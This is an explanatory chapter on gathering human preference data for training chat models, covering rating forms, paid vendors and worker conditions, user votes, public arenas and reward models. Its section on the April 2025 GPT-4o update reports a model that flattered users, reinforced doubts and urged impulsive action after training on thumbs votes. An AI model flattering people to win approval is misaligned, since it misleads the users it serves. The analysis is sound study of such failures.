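Experts can catch errors that others miss. For HelpSteer3, the vendors required a relevant degree for science prompts, software work experience for coding prompts, and fluency for prompts in other languages. Raters could use a search engine but not a chatbot. A bereavement counsellor could spot phrases that tend to hurt grieving people, but has no special knowledge of what Ruth would like.

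Target users are the people a response is for. Here that is Ruth, and nobody can ask her to rate drafts of her own condolence letter. People who lost a parent a year or two ago may be the nearest substitute. They know how it feels to receive such a letter, though not necessarily how it feels to a colleague with different customs.

Screening raters also introduces bias. OpenAI looked for contractors who matched its researchers' rankings about 75% of the time. Screening for agreement removes careless raters on factual questions, but on letters it also removes raters with different taste. Anthropic chose raters by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were. It had also tried having raters review each other's choices, and found that those who raised harder subjects got lower agreement scores.

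### A form for the condolence letter

The following form combines several of these choices. It collects scores and a comparison, uses an eight-point scale, and separates accuracy, tone and safety.

> Prompt: Write a 150-word letter of condolence to a colleague whose father has died.
>
> Read both letters in full. If you can't tell what the writer wants, skip the task.
>
> 1. Score each letter from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on:
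>    - request: is it a condolence letter of 130 to 170 words?
>    - accuracy: does it avoid details that the writer may have to correct?
>    - tone: would a grieving colleague be glad to receive it?
>    - overall quality
> 2. Could either letter hurt or pressure the reader? (yes or no for each)
> 3. Which letter is better? 1 = A much better, 2 = A clearly better, 3 = A somewhat better, 4 = A barely better, 5 = B barely better, 6 = B somewhat better, 7 = B clearly better, 8 = B much better
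> 4. Explain your choice in 10 to 50 words.
> 5. Optional: edit the better letter.
>
> Consider length only under "request".

One rater might answer as follows.

| Question | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 5 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 4 |
| Tone | 4 | 4 |
| Overall quality | 4 | 3 |
| Could hurt or pressure | No | No |
| Preference | 3 (A somewhat better) | |
| Reason | "Both letters are kind, but B runs 44 words over and offers nothing practical. If B had been shorter I would have found it hard to choose." | |
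| Edit | Cuts "I never met him, but I know him a little from your stories" | |

If the developer then keeps only "A wins", the reward model never learns that the preference was mild, that the rater liked both tones equally, or that A's invented details were a weakness. A second rater who finds the lighthouse unbearable and presses 1 produces the same label. The two raters might disagree about an ornate 150-word letter, but their labels would not show it. The reward model could learn from "A wins" that plain letters are better, or that shorter ones are.

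The accuracy question also needs care, because one sentence of instruction about invented details could change which draft wins. The prompt doesn't mention any stories about the father or any offer to call next week, so a rater who strictly follows OpenAI's advice about unstated facts would mark draft A down. Draft B invents less because it is so general. A more relaxed rater would reward A for the same details, since nobody could write the letter without making something up.

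### Signs of a faulty form

If the instructions never mention length, raters may treat a longer response as a more thorough one. A developer can check whether longer responses keep winning in pairs that score equally on everything else, or pad a few responses with empty sentences and see whether raters start to prefer them. Reward models can also learn to favour length, so a rule on the rating form may not be enough. HelpSteer3's guidelines favoured the shorter response in a tie, yet when Nvidia's newly trained Llama model was asked for a folk melody, it began with a long tutorial on musical notation, while the original model had started with the tune. That is a single example, but the problem is easy to check for.

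The order of the responses can also matter. HelpSteer2's raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, so the gap doesn't prove that order biased the raters. Randomizing the order would have made such bias easier to detect.

Two groups of raters may also use the same scale differently. In HelpSteer3, answers from Scale AI's raters clustered around "better" on each side, while answers from a second vendor, Translated, clustered near the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained their raters differently, but Translated's raters also had different prompts, which may have been easier. Having both vendors rate the same pairs would separate the two explanations.

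For its harmlessness data, Anthropic asked raters to provoke the assistant and choose the *more* harmful response. This kept conversations going in a bad direction, which helped find failures but gave the reward model few examples of handling a harmful request well. The researchers believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to ask raters for the better response.

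Very high agreement deserves suspicion too, because filtering can produce it. Weighted kappa measures agreement, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, and it counts large disagreements more than small ones. HelpSteer2's raw preferences scored 0.489. Keeping only the three closest answers to each pair, and removing pairs where even those were far apart, raised the score to 0.843. HelpSteer3 used the same filter and reports 0.890.

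Keeping only the three closest answers can remove careless ones, but on subjective tasks it can also hide real disagreement. Suppose five people compare drafts A and B on HelpSteer3's scale, where −3 means A is much better and 3 means B is much better. They answer −3, −3, −2, 2 and 3. The three closest answers are −3, −3 and −2, so the dataset records that A is much better, although two of the five clearly preferred B.

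## Buying and running a collection with paid raters

Once the form is ready, a developer needs people to fill it in thousands of times. Developers usually buy this work from a data vendor, a company that recruits raters and sells their judgements. Lambert describes such a purchase from the buyer's side, with a timeline for a six-week contract of about $500,000, which he considers small.

### Finding a vendor and booking raters

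A vendor can organise only a limited number of raters at once, so vendors choose among their customers. According to Lambert, they favour large budgets and famous names, and a newcomer can struggle to get data quickly. Vendors often discount the first batches to win a buyer. Lambert also says that some buyers received the data they had contracted for only after threatening legal or financial action, and that some vendors advertised customers they had never worked with. He names no companies, so readers can't check these claims with the vendors.

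The buyer and the vendor then agree on dates and on instructions, a long document that covers priorities and awkward cases. Raters for mathematics and coding need to be booked weeks ahead, and vendors plan their workforce months in advance, so a buyer whose policy isn't ready can't simply postpone. Because raters should be comparing the current policy's responses, the policy has to be running on a server they can reach before the first week begins, and the software for training on their answers has to work by then too. Written answers for instruction fine-tuning are easier to buy, since they don't depend on a particular version of the policy.

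### Six weekly deliveries

The vendor delivers labels every week. The buyer uses the first weeks for calibration, reading the labels to find out what raters misunderstood and changing the instructions. Suppose most raters mark draft A down in week one for its invented details, but the buyer thinks a letter needs them and tells the vendor so. The labels from week one will then contradict those from week three, and the buyer may have to throw the early ones away. Lambert expects buyers to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

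Between deliveries, the buyer trains a reward model on the labels so far, updates the policy, and sends raters responses from the new version. The buyer aims to see the data improving the model by week four or five. A first-time buyer may see no improvement, but is still under contract and so keeps paying for comparisons between responses from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that no final model uses, and he treats this as a cost of doing business.

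### Fourteen batches at Meta

The best-documented large collection is the one Meta made for Llama 2, a family of chat models released in 2023. Raters wrote a prompt, read responses from two variants of the model, and said which was better and by how much (*Llama 2*, 2023). Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, five of which appear below.

| Weekly batch | Comparisons | Average tokens in a conversation, with one response |
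|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 547 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 653 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 662 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 724 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,008 |

The batches grew because Meta added raters and they worked faster with practice. The last seven contain 80% of all the comparisons, so Meta collected most of its data when its raters were most experienced and its policy was strongest. Meta also asked raters to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones. It set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test its reward models, or 18% of the first batch but less than 0.5% of the last.

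As the policy improved, the share of pairs that raters marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply. Meta's explanation is that two good responses are hard to tell apart. These near-ties are poor value for money because they take at least as long to read as other pairs and are less useful for training the reward model. Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with raters on 80.7% of the pairs where one response was "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of the near-ties. The model's accuracy was still rising with more data when the collection ended.

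Meta trained five successive versions of the policy. Retraining sometimes made the policy lose a skill. For example, the third version, which Meta trained only on samples from the second, was worse at writing rhyming lines than earlier versions. For later versions, Meta added the best samples from all earlier rounds. It reports that this fixed the problem but gives no figures.

Candidates for the project sat four tests. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading and writing. Another had 31 questions on the quality of responses, and candidates passed if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26 of them. The other two covered sensitive topics and the writing of answers.

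Meta found that data from different vendors led to markedly different models. Partway through the collection, it compared 180 answers written by raters with answers from its model, and the model's were often as good. Meta stopped buying written answers at 27,540 and put the effort into collecting comparisons instead.

### What half a million dollars buys

Lambert gives no price per judgement, so suppose each costs $20. Then $500,000 buys 25,000 judgements, enough for about 8,300 pairs with three raters each. Suppose the developer discards half of the pairs from the first two weeks, that 22% of the rest average out to a tie, as in Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data, and that the developer drops those ties, as Nvidia did. About 5,400 pairs remain, at an effective cost of $92 each, compared with the $60 invoiced for three judgements.

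Pay rates give a rough check on the $20. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* quotes a job offer to copywriters that started at $45 an hour. Figures for Mercor, one of the largest vendors of expert work, give an estimate of the vendor's share. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. The news site Bianet puts its gross revenue at about $2 billion a year. If contractors therefore receive about 73 cents of every dollar customers pay, a $20 judgement would cover almost 20 minutes of a copywriter's time.

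That is generous for two short letters. A rater who spent eight minutes on them would cost the buyer about $8, but checking a long answer about tax law could easily take an hour. The table applies the same discards at three prices.

| Price of a judgement | Judgements for $500,000 | Pairs with three raters | Pairs left after discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 62,500 | 20,833 | 13,542 |
| $20 | 25,000 | 8,333 | 5,417 |
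| $50 | 10,000 | 3,333 | 2,167 |

At $20, one judgement on each of Llama 2's comparisons would have cost about $28 million. Meta doesn't report what it paid.

The developer could also buy a single judgement for each pair, which triples the number of pairs but gives no way to measure how often raters agree. A compromise is to have three people judge a fifth of the pairs and one person judge the rest. That averages 1.4 judgements per pair, so at $20 per judgement, $500,000 covers about 17,900 pairs, of which about 3,600 have enough judgements to measure agreement.

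### How Nvidia filtered its raters' answers

Nvidia paid for three to five judgements on every pair in HelpSteer3. The published data has 40,476 pairs, which needed at least 121,000 judgements and would cost about $2.4 million at the assumed price. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part. In the general part of the data, which includes requests for stories, 85% of raters came from the United States, Britain or Canada, so a reward model trained on it learns mostly North American and British taste. In the coding part, a quarter came from the United States, a fifth from India and 15% from Egypt.

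As in HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings of each pair that were closest to one another. They removed the pair if those three were more than two points apart, or if any rater had said that neither response was valid. Otherwise, they averaged the three ratings and rounded to the nearest whole number.

The scale has no zero, so "A slightly better" (−1) and "B slightly better" (1) are two points apart, and a pair that gets both ratings can still pass the filter. If the ratings are −1, −1 and 1, the average rounds to zero. Nvidia published such pairs as ties but didn't train its reward models on them.

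Wang and colleagues explain that wide disagreement suggests that a rater missed something or that the task was "overly subjective". Filtering out subjective tasks is a problem for a developer who wants to train a model on letters and stories, because it removes some of the cases the developer wants to learn about.

After filtering, weighted kappa was 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for prompts in other languages. People probably agree less often about stories than about code, but these figures can't show whether that is true because they cover only filtered answers.

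The instructions also shaped what raters noticed. Coding raters had to consider whether a program had enough comments, and 38% of their written reasons mentioned length or detail, compared with 31% for general prompts.

### Checking the raters

A buyer can hide two kinds of test among the ordinary work. A seeded pair has an answer the buyer already knows. For the condolence letter, it might pair a decent letter with one that calls Ruth "Jane". A repeated pair is one the rater judged some weeks earlier, now with the two responses in the opposite order. The buyer can also measure how often each rater agrees with others on the same pairs. Each kind of rater produces a different pattern of results on these checks.

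| Rater | Seeded pairs | Repeated pairs, order swapped | Agreement with other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with common taste | Nearly all right | Usually picks the same letter | High |
| Careful, with unusual taste | Nearly all right | Usually picks the same letter | Low |
| Guesses | About half right | Picks the same letter half the time | Near chance |
| Always picks the left-hand letter | About half right | Never picks the same letter | Near chance |
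| Asks a chatbot | Nearly all right | Usually picks the same letter | Ordinary or high |

A buyer who screened raters by agreement alone would dismiss careful raters with unusual taste along with those who guess. Seeded pairs distinguish the two groups. With 20 seeded pairs and a pass mark of 15, a guesser passes about 2% of the time, while a rater who is right 95% of the time almost always passes. If 100 raters share the 25,000 judgements, giving each of them 20 seeded pairs would cost $40,000, or 8% of the budget.

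Answers can also drift over the weeks as raters get tired, pick up habits from one another, or start to use the middle of the scale more. The responses change too, as Llama 2's near-ties show. To separate the two causes, a buyer can put the same 100 old pairs into every delivery. If the answers to those pairs change, the raters have changed, but if only the answers to new pairs change, the cause is probably the new responses.

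A rater who passes the work to a chatbot is the hardest to catch, because the chatbot will do well on all the checks in the table. The problem is common in neighbouring work. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers who pay people online for written answers, and 44% had seen signs of language models in their data. Most of that 44% had expected it, but half had not known what precautions to take. The figure is the share of researchers who noticed a problem, so it doesn't measure what share of answers came from a model.

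The researchers looked for signs that raters had used a chatbot, mostly a distinctive writing style and very fast work. Choosing between A and B leaves no writing to check, which is one reason to ask raters for a sentence of explanation. A buyer can also run several model judges on the same pairs and look more closely at any rater who matches one model on the close calls far more often than other raters do. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to answer like it, so a rater who suddenly starts to favor one model's responses may also be using a chatbot. These signs aren't proof, since a person can have the same preferences as a chatbot.

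Skilled workers also use chatbots to do their tasks. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) presents in Chinese an investigation of the trade that The Verge and New York Magazine published in March 2026. One retail expert had to write requests that a model would fail. Her time limit fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they couldn't answer it. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded like AI and, if it did, reword it.

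A television writer, whom the investigation calls Chris, was afraid of losing his place for being slow, so he read the instructions with the timer off and worked unpaid when he ran over. This made his recorded times shorter than his real ones. A buyer who looks for suspiciously fast raters could flag someone like Chris even though he worked carefully, and a vendor that sets time limits from such records will set them too low for everybody.

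### From crowd workers to professionals

Companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI built their businesses on large numbers of people who wrote and graded chat responses. According to the Verge investigation, developers worried by 2025 that models trained on such grades sounded clever but weren't reliable enough to be useful. Models improved faster at programming, where a computer can test the result. Developers then began paying professionals to write detailed standards for fields without such a test.

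On a typical project, a lawyer or copywriter writes a realistic request, an ideal answer, and a rubric. Other workers grade the rubrics, or use them to grade a model's responses. Some customers want only requests that the model handles badly, because it learns little from those it already handles well. On other projects, teams act out a company's work and produce a hundred or more emails, spreadsheets and meeting notes, which a second team uses to write harder tasks. One worker remembered spending 16 hours a day on these documents for several days.

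Hiring expert raters doesn't solve the problem of differing tastes. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, CNN, February 2026) describes how Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said the difficulty was that people find different things funny, and he now thinks the work needs experts on the humour of each place. A rubric written by one group of comedians reflects that group's sense of humour, just as a comparison records one rater's choice.

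Mercor selects its experts through video interviews run by an AI system and says it accepts 1% to 2% of applicants. Bianet reports that such interviews across the industry assess how people speak as well as what they know, including how often they say "um". Successful applicants on one Mercor project had to pass a background check and install monitoring software. None of these steps tests whether an applicant can write a comforting letter.

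Advertised pay varies widely. Mercor's experts can earn hundreds of dollars an hour, according to Gold. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by circe, describes a student who worked for Scale AI's platform Outlier. Outlier advertised $50 an hour for mathematics, but half of his tasks were reviews of other people's work, which paid $25. He earned nothing for a question the model solved quickly.

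### The workers' complaints and the vendors' replies

Many workers like the work itself. A former journalist whom the investigation calls Katya enjoyed her first Mercor project, in which she wrote requests, ideal answers and rubrics. The project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor later cancelled it. A later project was almost identical, but the requests also had to make the model fail. It allowed the same amount of time and paid $8 an hour less. The reporter spoke to more than 30 workers, and nearly all of those who discussed Mercor described the same pattern of growing demands, shorter time limits and lower pay. People with complaints may have been more willing to talk, but accounts from elsewhere are similar.

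Bianet interviewed a communications expert, Victoria, whose vendor tripled the number of people on her project and withheld pay for tasks that ran over a reduced time limit. Her work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours over her last two weeks, and she wasn't paid for the time she spent refreshing the page. Deniz, who worked for the Russian company Yandex, had lower pay but more stability and better managers, until an email ended his two-year project without notice. Secrecy makes it harder for workers to argue for better treatment. Mercor's contractors often don't know which company they are working for, and their contracts forbid them to tell even colleagues if they find out.

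Vendors say they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and to stop raters from using AI, since customers are paying for human expertise. The retail expert used AI despite the software, which shows that the worry is justified. According to the website AI Productivity, when Mercor cut pay on a project with about 5,000 workers, it said the replacement project offered steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours.

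Wang and colleagues report a more detailed defence from the vendors that worked on Nvidia's HelpSteer3. Scale AI said that it sets pay by skill and local living costs, shows the rate on its platform, and has a hotline for anonymous complaints and staff who review pay disputes. Translated said that its active raters earn at least their local minimum wage and can appeal against bad reviews. These are the companies' own descriptions, and Nvidia doesn't report checking them with raters.

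Some workers have taken their complaints to court. Bianet reports that in April 2026 Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that it had wrongly classed workers as contractors, failed to pay them for waiting time and monitored their screens too closely. Surge AI faces a class action over similar claims about pay and classification. Mercor faces several class actions over a security breach at another company that exposed recordings of interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers.

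The student at Outlier also lost his place without an explanation. The company messaged him that it had closed his account over a violation and couldn't give details. He told circe that AI bots had answered all his messages to Outlier, usually within a minute. Scale AI's description of its support staff may be accurate for the HelpSteer3 project but not for his.

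## Collecting preferences from users

A company with a popular chatbot can also collect judgements from its users. They are unpaid and judge responses to their own requests, so they know what they wanted, while a vendor's raters have to guess. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in a thousand of them judged one response a week, OpenAI would receive 500,000 judgements a week, twenty times as many as a $500,000 contract buys at $20 per judgement. But users follow no instructions, take no screening test, and often judge a response before they have used it.

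### Thumbs up and thumbs down

A thumbs vote records that a user liked or disliked one response enough to press a button. OpenAI finds the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The vote doesn't show what went wrong, which might be a false statement, a refusal or a tone the user disliked.

Votes are awkward to train on because each applies to a single response, while most preference training needs two responses to the same prompt. Lambert mentions Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), an algorithm designed for single labels. KTO makes approved responses more likely than they were under a fixed copy of the model, and disapproved ones less likely. Developers can give the two kinds of label different weights, which helps when one is much more common. Instead of using KTO, they can train a reward model to predict whether a response will get a thumbs-up, or have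 paid raters compare each disliked response with a new one.

Votes can be misleading because users may cast them before they know how well a response worked. Suppose Tom asks for the condolence letter, gets the ornate draft B, and presses thumbs-up because he thinks it makes him sound eloquent. A week later he learns that Ruth found it cold. He is unlikely to reopen the chat and change his vote, so the developer will probably still count the response as a success.

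### Who votes and who doesn't

Votes also come from an unrepresentative group of users. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot and 60% are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied users vote, all thumbs-up, and 1% of the others vote, all thumbs-down, there will be 120 positive votes and 40 negative ones, so 75% of the feedback will be positive.

Collecting votes from more users won't correct this, because the odds of a positive vote are the odds of satisfaction multiplied by the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users' voting rates. Here the odds of satisfaction are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the ratio is 2, so the odds of a positive vote are 3 to 1, and 75% of votes are positive. If dissatisfied users voted twice as often as satisfied ones, the same chatbot would get only 43% positive votes.

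A developer who knew the voting rates could correct the distortion by counting each thumbs-down twice, which gives 120 thumbs-up to 80 thumbs-down, or 60% positive. But the rates are hard to find because 98.4% of the users in the example never voted, and nobody knows how satisfied they were.

Comparing two versions of a model avoids the problem only if the voting rates stay the same. Suppose a new version satisfies the same number of people but makes them more enthusiastic, so that 3% of them vote instead of 2%. Positive feedback then rises from 75% to 82%. A model that compliments its users could plausibly have this effect. The same distortion affects training, because a reward model trained on votes learns the preferences of people who vote.

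### Two answers side by side

ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers to one request and asks the user to choose. The person who wrote the request makes the comparison, and a developer can train a reward model on it as it would on a paid rater's. Companies may also use these choices only to evaluate one model against another. Since the company decides which users see a pair, it can pick them at random and count how many ignore the question, which it can't do with voluntary thumbs votes.

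Asking users to choose between two answers interrupts people who wanted only one. ChatGPT once showed Lambert two answers from different test versions that were very close in content, and he uses them as an example of how noisy such data can be. A user in a hurry might pick whichever answer appears first. Lambert also notes that the beginning of a response has an outsized influence on which one people prefer, and this should matter more when they skim. Speed can also affect the choice, since users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too quickly.

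Preferences are easier to collect from users of image generators. Midjourney gives several pictures for each request, and users pick the one they want to keep. Lambert reports that such companies use those picks to fine-tune their models. Choosing is part of using the product, so users have a reason to look carefully.

### Copying, regenerating and leaving

A user's behaviour provides a signal even if they never click a feedback button. However, developers have to infer a judgement from each action, and most actions have at least two plausible explanations.

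| What Tom does | Favourable explanation | Unfavourable explanation | Possible training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the letter | He is sending it to Ruth | He is taking it to another chatbot for repairs | The copied letter beats an earlier draft he didn't copy |
| Asks for a new version | He wants a choice of letters | The first was unusable | The version he continues with beats the other |
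| Leaves | He has what he needed | He has given up | None without further evidence |

Regenerating is the most useful of the three, because it produces two responses to one prompt. But Tom saw the second letter only because he wasn't satisfied with the first, and he may settle for it because he is tired of trying. Training on how long people stay would be even riskier, because a model can prolong a conversation by giving incomplete answers.

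Companies publish little about how they use user behaviour in training. OpenAI lists usage patterns among the measures it compares when it tests a new model on users. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, lists interaction logs among the data Google collects and allows the company to use that data to improve its generative models. Google may therefore train on user behaviour, but the notice doesn't show that it turns copying or regenerating a response into a reward.

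Chats are also useful without any signal from the user, because other people can judge the responses to real requests. Google's reviewers read some Gemini chats, assess whether the responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google uses those suggestions to improve later responses.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users. In its first account, published within days, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and named the new training signal. Sycophancy here means flattering people or agreeing with their beliefs, even at the expense of the truth.

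OpenAI usually tests many small changes to training separately, then combines the promising ones into one model. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and to how recent the training data was. OpenAI already trained on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a response. The update added one calculated from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

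OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an invented example, Tom writes his own condolence letter with a line about a lighthouse and asks ChatGPT for an opinion. A frank reply advises him to cut the line, and a flattering one calls it beautiful. The main signal scores the frank reply 0.70 and the flattering one 0.60, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.50 and 0.90.

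If the thumbs signal has 10% of the total weight, the frank reply wins by 0.68 to 0.63. At 25%, the flattering reply wins by 0.675 to 0.65. The two replies tie at 20%, so if two new signals both favour flattery as strongly as the thumbs signal does, the frank reply could still win when each is tested alone at 15%, but lose when both are added. OpenAI did not publish its real weights.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their votes, side-by-side choices and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new version.

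But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each new model to see how it behaves, said that the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it was not on the testers' list of things to check, and some testers worried more about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It gave the good numbers more weight than a few people's unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

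The A/B tests were a weak check on this change because they measured thumbs ratings, and training had just increased the reward for responses that get a thumbs-up. A model that had learned to please the users who rate it at the expense of honesty would do well in both training and the tests.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage, user feedback and its own checks that the model was misbehaving. It flattered people, reinforced their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

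The two accounts are consistent, but they don't prove that thumbs votes were the main cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some users an early trial phase, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. For training, it planned to rely more on long-term satisfaction and to steer the model explicitly away from sycophancy. It did not promise to stop using thumbs votes, which it still described as often useful.

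### Whether users prefer flattery

The A/B results suggest that users liked a flattering model at first, but the same update also changed memory and the age of the training data, so the results can't show that flattery was the reason. A favourable average can also hide a minority who strongly disliked the new version.

Once everyone had the update, enough people objected that OpenAI thanked them for speaking up. Both the earlier approval and the objections could be sincere. One compliment on a letter is pleasant, and people may notice only after several days that the model praises everything they write. Lambert attributes sycophancy partly to the people who give feedback, and says developers often don't think to mention it in their instructions to raters. ChatGPT's ordinary users don't get such instructions.

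In a better test, researchers would randomly assign users to a frank or a flattering version of the same model for several months, then ask them whether the advice had turned out well and whether they had enjoyed it. Tom's opinion of the letter on the day he writes it and his opinion after Ruth replies are both preferences, but a thumbs vote records only the first.

### How public arenas rank models

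Jia and colleagues took their comparisons from LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. Visitors vote for one of two answers, or for a tie, without seeing which models wrote them, so they can't simply favour a famous brand.

The site turns the votes into scores. The usual formula, adapted from chess ratings, gives the probability that model A beats model B as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

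where *R*_A and *R*_B are the two models' scores. A computer searches for the set of scores that makes all the recorded votes most probable, usually treating a tie as half a win for each side. Two models never have to meet directly, because the votes that link each of them to other models also determine the gap between them.

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its votes against the lower-rated model, while one with a 10-point lead should win 51.4%. It takes about 50 direct votes to distinguish a 100-point lead from a tie but about 4,800 for a 10-point lead, so small differences in rank may mean very little.

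The score is also an average over whatever visitors happen to ask, so a model that writes excellent letters and bad code can tie with one that does the opposite. Visitors can easily judge length, layout and friendliness, but few will check a date or run a program before voting. Arena's Style Control setting partly corrects for this by adding terms to the scoring formula for differences in length and formatting. If longer answers win more often whichever model writes them, the formula attributes that advantage to length rather than to the model.

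Arena's comparisons are useful to developers as well as readers. The site has released datasets containing the requests, both responses and the votes. Some developers receive more of this data than others, and those who receive it can train a model to win votes.

### The Llama 4 variant

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Its announcement, quoted in a reader's comment on the blog thezvi, advertised an arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. That version ranked second, but it differed from the Maverick that people could download.

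The experimental version fell to fifth with Style Control on, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the model, with the requests, responses and votes. The experimental version consistently wrote longer responses with more formatting and often used emoticons. The standard Maverick ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

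In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its rules to prevent similar confusion. AI News reports that Meta described the model to TechCrunch as a "chat optimized version" that also did well on the arena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test questions. He blamed the uneven quality people saw elsewhere on services that had not finished setting up the models.

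The fall from second to 32nd is strong evidence that tuning a model for conversation can raise its rank, but it doesn't show how much worse the standard model was. The Decoder notes that score differences on the arena were often marginal, and that an older Qwen model ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The fall was smaller under Style Control, which suggests that length and formatting explain part of the experimental version's success. A friendlier tone could also have helped, since Style Control adjusts only for features that a program can measure.

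A reader on thezvi's blog suspected that Meta had tried at least seven model variants before choosing one. Trying several variants raises the best score even if none is better than the others. If seven equally good models each get a score with a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will be nearly 14 points too high on average. A developer can avoid this by choosing the best variant on one set of votes and reporting its score on a new set.

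### Permission to train on chats

A company's terms determine which conversations it may train on. The table summarises the rules for personal accounts from the help pages *Data controls in ChatGPT* (OpenAI) and *Is my data used for model training?* (Anthropic), and from Google's notice. These rules were current in the second half of 2026, except for Google's starting position, which comes from an earlier version of its notice.

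| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting that allows training | Improve the model for everyone | Model Improvement | Keep activity |
| Starting position | On for Free, Plus and Pro | User makes a choice at sign-up | On for adults in March 2025 |
| Effect of sending feedback with the setting off | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation | Anthropic stores the whole conversation and may train on it | Google may use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats |
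| Mode that keeps chats out of training | Temporary chat | Incognito chat | Temporary chat |

Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users switched training on, as *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) explains. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) then gave existing users until 8 October to choose a setting, after which they had to choose one to continue. The company describes this as allowing training if the user agrees, but the policy allows training "unless you opt out through your account settings", as quoted in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms.

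Users who allow training also let Anthropic keep their new and resumed chats for five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic keeps feedback for up to five years and unlinks it from the user's identity before using it. Even without permission for general training, Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its usage policy.

The March 2025 version of Google's notice called the Keep activity setting Gemini Apps Activity. Google now deletes saved activity after 18 months unless the user chooses another period, but keeps chats that its reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. When Keep activity is off, Google can still make anonymised data from chats to improve its services. Voice and video recordings have a separate setting, and by default Google doesn't use them for improvement.

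Opting out of training at OpenAI affects only new conversations, according to the company's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. Even if users have opted out, OpenAI may use their sessions in Daybreak, one of its Trusted Access programmes, which allow more sensitive work such as cyber defence.

OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, and Anthropic's consumer rules don't cover its commercial products. The conversations that companies may train on therefore include many personal requests but fewer made under an employer's contract. When users have opted out, companies can generally train on a conversation only if the user pressed a thumbs button. These consent rules add to the selection effect that already distorts the votes.

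## Turning comparisons into a reward

An algorithm such as GRPO needs a score for every response, but raters and users mostly supply choices between two responses. Developers usually turn these choices into scores with a reward model. They take an existing language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number, and train it to score the preferred response in each pair higher. The reward model can then score responses that nobody has rated.

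### Fitting scores to choices

The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives letters A and B the scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that a rater prefers A to

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

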